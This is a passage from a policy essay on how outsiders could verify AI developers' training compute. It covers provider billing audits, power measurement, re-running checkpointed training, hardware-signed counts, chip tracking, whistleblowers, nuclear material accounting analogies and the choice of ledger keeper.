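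They designed these audits for a different purpose, to enforce possible limits on how much computing foreign providers may sell to certain customers. In July 2026, neither such limits nor a system for accrediting the auditors existed. They class the method as novel, fairly intrusive and of medium effectiveness, and admit that most of their proposals depend partly on documents that the companies being checked could falsify.

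For R-17, the provider at site C would report about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 30 days of training. That is more than twice what the developer reported for the whole run, so the developer would have to claim that most of the work at site C was for something else. The provider's report would not expose a smaller understatement. If the developer had reported 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, site C's figure would be well below that total, because 86% of the chip-hours were at sites the developer owns. Providers would also have to pool their records to catch a customer that rents from several of them, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest copying the arrangements that banks use to share signs of fraud.

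The check is much weaker when the developer and the provider are one company. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, on chips it designs, so there is no rental bill and no sale of chips by an outside manufacturer. The regulator would be comparing records from two departments that answer to the same chief executive. The comparison would still catch honest mistakes, but to detect fraud, the regulator would need evidence from the electricity supplier or the factory that made the chips.

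European regulators also face the problem that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to figures that Erben and colleagues cite. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its providers for usage data and submits it as proof. This would help honest developers show that they are honest, but a dishonest one would not ask for the data. Its refusal would be more conspicuous if most of its competitors had agreed to take part.

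### Measuring power at the chips

A verifier could also estimate a job's size from the extra energy that chips use while working, instead of relying on records. Suppose the verifier runs a known job of 10¹⁸ operations and finds that it takes 4 million joules more than leaving the chips idle. A second job that takes 10 million joules more than idling would then be about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The estimate is rough because chips also use energy to move data, and the amount varies with the model's design.

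In an experiment published in September 2026, a researcher trained small language models of many shapes on two Nvidia V100s, an older type of chip, joined by a fast link. The verifier could not see the code but had three signals: the power each chip drew, how busy its memory was, and how much data crossed the link. PyTorch's FlopCounterMode provided the true number of operations for comparison.

The researcher kept 88 configurations in which the chips were busy at least 80% of the time, and ran each one ten times. The researcher then calibrated the estimator on a random two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this with 200 different random splits.

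| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Simple formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Simple formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

The simple formula worked better without the memory and link signals. This is encouraging because a power meter is much easier to install than equipment that reads traffic between chips. Workloads built to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25%.

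An estimate with errors this small would expose the false report on R-17, which is wrong by a factor of 16. The errors are also within the 30% that the European Commission tolerates, but they are medians, so half of the configurations had larger ones. The results may not carry over to a real data centre. Two V100s can't train a modern language model, so the script only imitated training by running a few steps on random tokens. All the jobs used 16-bit numbers, and a calibration for 16-bit arithmetic would give wrong answers for a run in 8-bit. The readings came from the chips' own sensors, through software that the operator of a real data centre would control. The same person designed the estimator and the attempts to fool it.

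Many of the errors probably wouldn't average out across thousands of chips. In a large run every chip does nearly the same work, so if the design of the model makes the estimate 15% too low on one chip, it will be about 15% too low on all of them. The verifier would get a more accurate estimate by calibrating on a job that resembles the declared run, but this requires the developer to disclose more about the model.

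Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided relying on sensors under the operator's control by measuring the current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current without touching the circuit. He used 23.4 hours of recordings to build a program that learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and answering queries) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of training, including those he had disguised in five ways. When he hid training among permitted work, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

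The program detects training but doesn't count operations, so it could show that R-17 ran for 60 days when the developer had reported four days, but not how much it computed in that time. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a verifier with a sensor on each of R-17's 80,000 chips would get about 9,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to react only when many chips raised alarms together, which seems workable for a large run because its chips work in step. A more serious weakness is that the program has to learn from a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the program can later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

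### Running part of the training again

If the developer lets the verifier see the model, the verifier can repeat some of the training. Repeating all of R-17 would take another 1.45 × 10²⁶ operations, so in practice the verifier repeats only samples. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training from that point. The verifier picks a stretch between two checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains on the same data in the same order, and compares the result with the later one. It can count the operations in that stretch and multiply by the number of stretches to get the total.

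*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes this kind of sampling and notes that checking more stretches gives more assurance but takes more work. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) gave the idea its usual name. In a proof-of-learning, the developer's log of checkpoints and data serves as evidence that it did the computation behind the final model.

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built and tested a version for scientific research. The developer computes one hash covering all the checkpoints from a period of training and enters it in a public ledger. A random draw then decides which stretches of training the verifier will repeat. Because the draw comes after the hash is recorded, the developer can't prepare those stretches and fake the others. The developer may then delete the checkpoints for the stretches that weren't drawn.

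If a share *s* of the stretches is fake and the verifier repeats *k* of them, it finds at least one fake with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With 1% fakes, repeating 100 stretches gives a 63% chance of finding one, and repeating 300 gives about 95%. With 10% fakes, repeating 29 is enough for 95%.

The tests covered 2,700 training runs, some honest and some not. The system combined repeated computation with statistics on how the parameters had changed at each step, and it wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. The repeats contributed more than the statistics, because fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked as normal as honest ones, and only repeating the computation exposed them. Each check took under 1.5 seconds, but the models had at most 500,000 parameters, and R-17 has two million times as many.

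At that size, saving checkpoints more often reduces the computing needed for a check but increases the storage. Suppose R-17 takes a million steps of 24 million tokens each, and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. A checkpoint takes about 14 terabytes, at 14 bytes per parameter, so all 10,000 would fill 140,000 terabytes. If the verifier draws its samples every day and the developer then deletes the checkpoints it doesn't need, the developer has to keep only about 2,300 terabytes at a time, plus the samples. Repeating 300 of the 100-step stretches between checkpoints would take 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the run, and would occupy 20,000 chips for about six days. Saving a checkpoint every ten steps would cut the computing to 0.3% of the run and multiply the storage by ten.

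The formula also assumes the kind of cheating that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to catch, in which scientists claim training they never did. The main worry here is training that goes unreported. The developer of R-17 did more training than it admits, so it wouldn't need to fake many stretches. It could present the last sixteenth of the run as the whole run, and every stretch would pass when the verifier repeated it.

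The verifier therefore has to check the ends of the log as well as samples from the middle. The first checkpoint should be a new model filled with random numbers generated from a declared starting value, and the last should be the model that the developer released. The verifier can compare hashes to confirm that every stretch begins with exactly the parameters that the previous one ended with. A developer that wanted to leave out most of the run would then have to hide a huge change inside a single stretch. A random sample of 30 of the 625 stretches in the false log would have only a 5% chance of including it. But the parameters would change much more in that stretch than in its neighbours, so the verifier should also repeat the stretches with the largest changes.

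Forgery remains a problem even with these precautions. Nguyen and colleagues cite later research showing that an attacker can construct logs that pass the original proof-of-learning check with less work than honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both resistance to forgery and use on very large models as unsolved, and the tests on small models have not solved either problem.

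### Whether the repeat has to match exactly

A verifier that honestly repeats a stretch of training may still get a slightly different model. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. On thousands of chips, partial results may arrive in a different order each time. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

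Nguyen and colleagues deal with this by allowing a small difference, measured relative to how far the parameters moved during the stretch. This is simple, but a forger can exploit the allowance. Requiring an exact match would prevent this, but engineers disagree about how burdensome that would be.

Critics of exact matching say every part of the system would have to behave identically each time, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the developer's own fast routines and the supply of data. Some of this software belongs to other companies, and any update could break the match without anyone noticing. The requirement would burden honest developers too, and they might move their work to chips that nobody monitors.

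Supporters answer that much AI software already gives identical results under identical conditions, and that developers want this anyway because it makes reinforcement learning more stable. The best published evidence comes from running models rather than training them. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced the output of language models exactly, without slowing the original software, by recording the details that determine the order in which numbers are added. The method could also imitate one type of Nvidia chip on another. It fails if the software lets several processes add to the same number in whichever order they finish.

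One prominent critic has since conceded the point for running models but not for training, where each step depends on all the steps before it. Saved checkpoints partly answer this objection, because the verifier has to reproduce only a short stretch of the run. Even after Cankaya's result, the cost of making a run on tens of thousands of chips exactly repeatable is still unknown. Until somebody tries, it is more realistic for training to accept results within a tolerance and agree on a procedure for mismatches, which could come from fraud, a faulty chip or a bug in the verifier's software.

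Repeating the work is also the first of these methods to expose the developer's most valuable secrets, because the verifier needs the parameters, the data and the training program. The verifier could work inside the developer's building, on computers with no outside connection, and take away only the result of the comparison, but the developer would still have to trust those computers.

### Signed records from the chips

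Under the most ambitious proposals, a chip would count its own operations and sign the count with a secret key that its owner can't read. Verifiers would then no longer depend on the developer's own logs.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller processor, called a guarantee processor. All instructions and data going to and from the chip would pass through this processor. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of the guarantee processor's key, and the chip could also destroy itself. Guarantee processors at different sites would exchange signed messages, so they could add up their operation counts and issue one statement, for example that a model took less than 10²⁵ operations to train. The verifier would not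 learn the exact total or anything about the model's design.

This would expose the false report on R-17, because the processors would not sign it. But the statement would cover only chips that have the device. If the chips at site C lacked it, the count would come to 1.24 × 10²⁶, and the verifier would have to know about the third site to see that the count was incomplete. Someone also has to program a counting rule into the processors in advance. The processors can easily count operations, but determining whether synthetic data or a teacher model belongs in the total would require them to trace where every file came from.

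Nobody has built the whole system, but some parts exist. Nvidia's H100 can already prove to a customer which software it is running and keep the data secret from the data centre's owner. According to Petrie and colleagues, as of April 2025 this protection did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, so it could not cover a large training run, though Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would support such jobs. They are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure. Chips already in data centres would not have the enclosure, so for several years the signed counts would cover only part of a developer's fleet.

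Each rival government would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with the design or the factory. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and monitoring the supply chain. Sceptics reply that researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Researchers have also hidden a flaw in a chip by changing its chemistry slightly, and inspectors would struggle to find such a flaw even with an electron microscope.

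A draft design from 2026 puts the monitoring outside the chips. Simple devices attached to the network cables would compute hashes of all the data that passes and send only the hashes to the verifier. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random. The developer would then have to produce the original data in a secure room and repeat the computation to show that the declared work explains it. Such devices could be added to existing data centres. The target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

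Recording traffic works best for running models, where the traffic to and from the chips is modest. During training, chips exchange so much data that the devices could record only random samples of it. When training spans several sites, a verifier must also check what travels between them. One suggestion is to require every hash of data leaving site A to match a hash of data arriving at site B or C, so that nothing can go to a fourth site unnoticed. The draft treats multi-site training as an unusual case that bigger data centres will probably make unnecessary, but a verifier would be unwise to count on that, because Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres. The low-communication methods that make such runs easier would also help the verifier, because a link that carries less than one gigabit per second is simple to record in full.

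## How can an outsider check that no computing is missing from the ledger?

A verifier could repeat parts of run R-17, confirm every operation the developer declared for it, and still miss a second model that the developer trained on other chips. To rule this out, the verifier has to check that the ledger is complete as well as accurate. Baker and colleagues distinguish between possible undeclared work at data centres the verifier knows about and possible data centres that nobody has declared.

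A developer that wants to hide computing will put it where inspectors are least likely to find it, so a strong check at known sites can't make up for a weak search for secret sites, or vice versa. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret runs at known sites but only 40% of secret sites, a developer that uses a secret site has about a 40% risk of being caught. It could also split the computing between the two. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it might hide 6 × 10²⁵ at known sites and 5 × 10²⁵ elsewhere, which together break the limit although neither does alone. Baker and colleagues would therefore leave a margin, for instance by looking in each place for amounts as small as half the limit.

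### Converting declared work into chip-hours

At a known site, the verifier compares a measurement of what the chips did with the work the developer declared. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, using chip-hours, power or the physical pattern of each job. All three assume that somebody has separately confirmed the declared work, for example by re-running samples of it. Otherwise, a developer could hide a secret run by attributing its computing to invented customers.

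The chip-hour method is the simplest. The verifier counts the hours in which chips were active, perhaps with an electricity meter on each server, and calculates how many of those hours the declared work needed:

**Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)**

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. At an assumed model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 50%, the run should take 56 million chip-hours. An honest developer that reached only 35% would have used 79 million. The other roughly 24 million, or 30% of the total, would look unexplained even though every chip was working on the declared run.

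The verifier assumes a high MFU on purpose. If it assumed 35% and the developer secretly reached 50%, the declared run would appear to need 79 million chip-hours but use only 56 million. The developer could use the difference for another run of 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B took. Any assumption in between allows some of both errors, which the table gives in millions of chip-hours.

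| Assumed MFU | Explained by the declared run | Honest developer at 35%: falsely unexplained | Dishonest developer at 50%: free to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| 45% | 62 | 18 | 6 |
| 40% | 69 | 10 | 14 |
| 35% | 79 | 0 | 24 |

The verifier can narrow the gap by choosing the utilisation figure more carefully. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% across different jobs and machines, so a single figure for all AI work would be useless. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best MFU that anyone has reached on similar jobs and clusters, or calculating what the hardware should allow. The developer could also give the verifier its code, without changing how fast it runs, so that the verifier can time it. If the code reaches 36% on similar chips, a reported 35% is no longer suspicious, though the verifier should still ask why the code is so slow.

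Another remedy is to help the honest developer reach the assumed MFU, possibly with compensation. Between rival states, this would mean giving technology to a competitor, but the competitor would gain only a limited amount because training runs already commonly reach about half of the theoretical maximum.

The verifier also needs to check the chip's peak rate. A chip maker colluding with the developer could understate it, which would make the declared work appear to take more hours than it did. The verifier could test the chip against a known one or, with much more effort, examine its circuits.

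### Counting operations from power

Instead of counting hours, the verifier can estimate how many operations the chips performed from the power they drew:

**Operations performed = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt**

P(t) is the power in watts at time t, and E(t) is the number of operations the chips perform per joule at that time. E changes with the number format, the temperature, the age of the chip and the amount of data it moves. It also falls when the chip runs faster, because power then rises more steeply than the rate of operations.

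The result includes repeated operations, which the declared total leaves out. The verifier therefore needs an allowance for them:

**Operations explained = declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)**

Suppose the chips used 60 gigawatt-hours and averaged 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, the efficiency of a 700-watt chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. They would have performed about 1.23 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer declared 10²⁶ and the verifier makes no allowance for repeated operations, 2.3 × 10²⁵ are unexplained. If the verifier allows 1.2 operations performed for each one the model needs, only about 3 × 10²⁴ remain unexplained.

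A generous allowance again helps a dishonest developer, which could avoid repeats and use the allowance for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules set a maximum ratio. A ratio of one would be the easiest to check, but it would make training substantially less efficient. It suits answering customers much better, because models normally don't repeat operations when generating text.

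A verifier also can't apply the strictest version of both methods to the same training run. Assuming the highest possible MFU means assuming that the developer repeats operations where this saves time, while a ratio of one means assuming that it repeats none.

The same power reading might correspond to one number of operations in training and another in answering queries, so the developer could pick whichever explanation is most convenient for each server. Baker and colleagues would reject a set of explanations if it implies that the developer assigned work to its machines inefficiently. However, some honest choices look inefficient, such as running chips below full capacity so that customers get faster answers.

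### Matching the pattern of each job

The third method uses a job's physical signature, which is the way its power draw and data traffic vary over time. The verifier works out the signature to expect, either by running the declared job on similar chips under its own control or by modelling it. It then counts only the chip-hours whose readings match:

**Chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected signature**

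This avoids guessing the MFU. If 77 million of the honest developer's 79 million chip-hours match, fewer than 3% are unexplained, however slow the run was. It also complements the chip-hour method, because a secret, faster way to train would probably change the signature too.

In return, the verifier needs finer measurements and more knowledge of the developer's code. A few standard meters can record the power used by a whole data centre, but that total includes cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately could mean fitting thousands of devices, each between a chip and its power supply. No one has established whether a developer could finish a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature. If this is practical, a matching signature would not show that the chip-hours were used for the declared work.

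None of the methods handles non-AI work very well. AI chips can also run weather simulations or physics calculations, which need their own checks. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors where possible. They also suggest asking whether a company's claims about such work are plausible, since an AI company that says it spent $1 billion on weather simulations should attract attention.

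The verifier can also reduce the number of chips that need a full explanation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an outside link that can carry only questions and answers, not the much larger updates that training requires. If 60,000 of a site's 100,000 chips worked under such limits, the verifier could concentrate on the other 40,000. Training methods that need less communication make this harder because the limits have to be tighter.

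### How large a gap is too large

Whichever method the verifier uses, some computing will stay unexplained, and this matters more for larger fleets. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If 5% of that is unaccounted for, the gap is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a large model.

| Chips | FLOP in a year | Share equal to 10²⁵ FLOP | Share equal to 10²⁶ FLOP |
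|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 8% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 0.08% | 0.8% |

For a million chips, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the computing to rule out a single hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. None of the methods above looks likely to be that precise. Baker and colleagues accept this, and think sensors outside the chips are most useful where a small undeclared share of the computing would not be a major concern. They expect such a share to matter least in the early years of an agreement, because fleets keep growing and the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling.

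Shorter accounting periods make a fast secret run easier to detect. The fleet of 100,000 chips performs about 10²⁶ FLOP a month, so a hidden run of that size would take up almost the whole fleet if the developer did it in one month. If the developer spread it over a year, it would take only 8% of the fleet's computing each month, which is much easier to mistake for measurement error.

When the verifier adds up many readings, random errors mostly cancel out, but a bias that every reading shares does not. Suppose the verifier divides the fleet into 1,000 equal groups, and each group's reading is wrong by a random amount of around 10%. Some readings are too high and others too low, so the error in the total is about 10% ÷ √1,000, or 0.3%, which is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year. But if a wrong figure for the chips' energy efficiency makes every reading 5% too low, the total misses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however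 many groups there are.

The verifier can look for a constant bias by running a job with a known number of operations. It can also watch for changes in the gap, because a constant bias should produce a similar gap every month and a new secret run should widen it. But if a secret run was already under way when measurement began, the verifier may mistake it for part of the bias.

A gap by itself shouldn't lead to a penalty. Baker and colleagues list responses from least to most burdensome, beginning with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. After that, the verifier could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the cluster, or impose a partial penalty. An honest developer with poor records could usually end the process at the first step, if its staff can still find out what the chips were doing.

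### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with the same arithmetic for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian plants to weapons, and one of its tools is a comparison between a plant's books and its measured stock. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, which draws on IAEA texts, gives a formula that amounts to:

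**MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 5,000 and ships 4,900. According to its books, it should have 300 left, but inspectors measure 290, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kilograms. If measurements of material coming in and going out have an error of 0.5%, and measurements of the stock have an error of 1%, the combined uncertainty is about 35 kilograms. The missing 10 could easily be measurement error.

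The missing plutonium could also have been taken to make a bomb. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, according to the website of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. For plutonium, the IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms, which is less than 0.2% of a year's throughput in a plant this size. The developer with a million chips has much the same problem, because 10²⁶ FLOP is a small share of the computing those chips can do in a year.

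The Department of Energy distinguishes between places that hold countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, and places that process material in bulk. With countable items, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. In bulk processing, inspectors expect some difference. A compute ledger contains both kinds of account. Chips are countable, so if a site should have 40,000 and has 39,990, the developer needs to explain the missing ten. Computing operations are more like bulk material, because the verifier can only measure them approximately.

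Several nuclear accounting practices would transfer well. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, accountants draw up the balance for a defined area of a plant, and inspectors supplement it with other tools, such as seals and cameras. Separate balances for sites A, B and C would likewise show where a gap arose. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* has an entry for the shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what one plant reports sending and what the next reports receiving. The compute equivalent is a difference between the provider's bill for site C and the developer's log. IAEA inspectors also work to a detection time, the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. A compute verifier that drew up its balance only once a year might not discover a 60-day run until ten months after it ended.

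The IAEA (2022) maintains a glossary that fixes the meaning of such terms, but AI researchers already use "compute accounting" in two different senses.

Unlike plutonium, computing leaves no closing stock to check at the end of the year. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium a plant didn't use, but unused chip-hours can't be stored, so the verifier has to take measurements throughout the year. The result of a diversion is also easier to hide, because a bomb-maker needs the missing plutonium itself, while a developer can copy a finished model to a few disks and leave the chips where they were.

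Better training methods lower the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model every year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. A gap in the ledger that was harmless when the parties signed an agreement could therefore be alarming five years later.

Nuclear inspectors also learned not to rely on declared plants alone. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early system concentrated on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a broad range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

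### Following the chips

A verifier can look for undeclared data centres by tracing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce agreements on AI, puts total production at 20.2 million chips and the number traceable to the company that owns them at 15.7 million. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a million chips running at the peak rate used above would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. One owner is unlikely to have them all, but the production figures alone can't rule it out.

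Records of chip sales are good at the start of the supply chain and get worse further along it. Some customers buy directly from a designer such as Nvidia, and others buy from server makers or from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Many small resellers operate across many countries, and documents can be forged. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the effectiveness of checking export documents as low by itself, and that of on-site inspections as high.

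Even inspectors on site could be misled by fake equipment. Prosecutors in a 2026 US case allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China and replace them with non-working replicas bearing serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should read the labels and also test whether the equipment works.

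The verifier could instead ask the owner to send in chips. A public authority would keep a register of chips, pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office. If 5% of the registered chips are somewhere else, 60 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sending 60 chips is a small burden for an owner of 100,000. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, the owner would replace about 450 chips a year.

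A cheaper check measures how quickly a chip answers a signed message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds, round trip, can be at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and a bill that would require location checks on exported chips passed a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2026. The method cannot locate chips in a warehouse or in transit, and a determined operator can interfere with the timing.

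All these checks apply only to registered chips. The sealed processors that Petrie and colleagues propose have a similar limit, because they could provide evidence only about the chips that have them.

### Finding out who is renting

A developer can hide a site by renting it under another name. Avellar and Grunewald want chip sellers to collect more information about customers in high-risk cases, including their parent companies, main shareholders and top executives, and the addresses where the chips will be used. Providers that rent out chips could ask the same questions. The answers would let a verifier see when two apparently separate customers belong to the same developer.

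Providers need to establish who controls each customer before they share records with each other. Suppose four providers each supply 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a different company. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the pooled records won't show that it all went to one developer unless somebody knows that the developer controls all four companies. Identity checks are also most reliable when the computing is sold. They can't show that a company changed owners a month later, or that it is letting someone else use its chips.

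The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stronger arrangement. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and a provider would confirm the notice before granting access to a large amount of computing. A dishonest developer could then leave a site off the ledger only if the provider was careless or complicit. The Board notes that developers could still rent in a country that doesn't take part. As of July 2026, US export rules did not close this gap because they did not directly regulate renting chips remotely, though a bill in Congress would allow such regulation.

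### Looking for buildings and power

Large data centres are hard to hide, so a verifier could compare the sites in the ledger with a list like Epoch AI's, which relies on satellite images and permits. But the images don't show whose jobs run inside a building, so they can't reveal that a developer has rented part of a well-known site and left it out of the ledger.

Smaller sites are harder to spot. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of the server and cooling, and 40% utilisation:

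| Chips at the site | Power | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years |

A site drawing 140 megawatts uses more than a sixth as much electricity as San Diego, but one drawing 14 megawatts could pass for an ordinary factory. *How to Catch a GPU* considers facilities from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would give the same performance). It distinguishes between searches that a state can make alone, those that need access to the other country's airspace, and those that need help from electricity companies. It concludes that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

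Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because a state could hide data centres underground or under water. But hiding them this way makes the violator's task harder, since few companies have experience building data centres under water and each contractor adds people who know about the site.

### People who would know

Many people would have to keep the secret if a developer hid computing on this scale. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in the published credits for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists mostly leave out technicians, suppliers and builders. A hidden job at a known site might involve only researchers, managers and the staff who run the cluster. A hidden data centre would also involve construction workers, security guards, chip suppliers and the people who pay the bills.

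Suppose each person who knows about unreported computing has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20, it is 18%. The real chance is probably lower, since a violator would pick loyal people and tell each of them as little as possible. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people may need to know.

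Employees need a safe way to report. If only whistleblowers visited the verifier's office, the employer could easily identify them, so Baker and colleagues would have all relevant employees visit regularly, for the same length of time. During the visit, an employee could use a guarded computer to read the ledger entries about their own work and say whether they are correct. An engineer who spent March training a model at site C would notice if the ledger listed the site's chips as idle that month. Employees could report such errors without knowing about any violation.

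Rewards for whistleblowers could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers $600 million in 2023, paying them 10% to 30% of the fines their information led to. Rewards also tempt people to make false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently.

Interviews can yield evidence even from people who don't intend to reveal anything. Two managers may both say that a site was closed for repairs, but give different dates or name different contractors. The parties would need to agree on the questions in advance, so that an inspector couldn't use the interview to learn trade secrets. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready for use, because they need no new technology, but admit that nobody knows how reliable they would be against a state that controls its employees closely.

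### Does dispersed training defeat the search?

If developers can train one model across many small sites, a search for large buildings may miss the training. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of trying to find secret data centres, partly because new training methods let many data centres work as one. They assume a well-resourced state is trying to evade detection, and they think a verifier might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

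The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even across several locations. Governments can follow these companies' chip purchases, and providers know who is renting large amounts of computing. Heim and Pilz also argued that each site would still be too big to keep secret, and that connecting smaller sites would require large amounts of fibre, which means visible construction work.

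The point about fibre looks weaker now, because the low-communication training that Google DeepMind simulated wouldn't require a new cable. Frontier runs may need more capacity, but I wouldn't rely on construction work to reveal a secret run.

The point about ownership holds up much better, because dispersing the chips doesn't reduce the number a developer needs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days takes about 16,000 chips at 40% utilisation. In one building they would draw about 22 megawatts. Spread across 16 buildings, they would draw only 1.4 megawatts per site, and satellites would be of little use. The developer would still have to buy or rent 16,000 chips, worth almost half a billion dollars at $30,000 each. If spreading them out lowered utilisation to 30%, it would need 21,000.

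Both sides would watch the owners and buyers of chips, so they disagree less than it seems. They differ mostly in whom they have in mind. A company that buys from Nvidia and rents from Amazon would find it very hard to assemble that many chips without leaving records, but a state that makes its own chips or has stockpiled smuggled ones might manage it. Against such a state, Baker and colleagues put more trust in tracking chips from the factory onwards and in whistleblowers, both of which can work even when the sites are small.

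Reinforcement learning could strengthen the pessimists' case, since it is easier to spread over small sites than pre-training. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this is highly uncertain. The total number of chips would still matter, but the verifier would have to track them in smaller lots, for which sales records are worst.

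## Who should keep the ledger, and what are the dangers?

A verifier can trace chips and test job records only if someone keeps the records and lets the verifier see them. The record keeper could be the developer, an independent auditor, the compute providers acting together, a national regulator or an international body. Each would see different parts of the developer's computing and have its own reason to misstate the total or overlook an error.

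| Keeper | What it can see | Whom it answers to | Reason to misstate or overlook | Nearest working precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every job and its purpose | Its board and investors | Wants to stay below thresholds | A company's own financial books |
| Independent auditor | What the developer shows it, and bills from suppliers | Its client and, in finance, a professional regulator | Wants to keep the client | Financial audit |
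| Compute providers jointly | Chips and hours at rented sites | Their shareholders and regulators | Want to keep large customers | Banks' checks for money laundering |
| National regulator | Whatever the law makes companies hand over | Government and courts | Protects national companies, lacks staff | Reports from data centres approved to receive US chips |
| International body | Whatever its member states agree to open | Member states | Avoids quarrels with powerful members | Nuclear inspections |

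### What each keeper would know

Only the developer knows which model each job served, so any other keeper has to start from the developer's labels. The developer gains from a low total near a threshold, but before a stock-market listing it may want investors to think that all its chips are busy. It may also prefer to write little down, and to keep its records vague, if it expects them to appear in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A rule would therefore have to specify what the ledger must contain.

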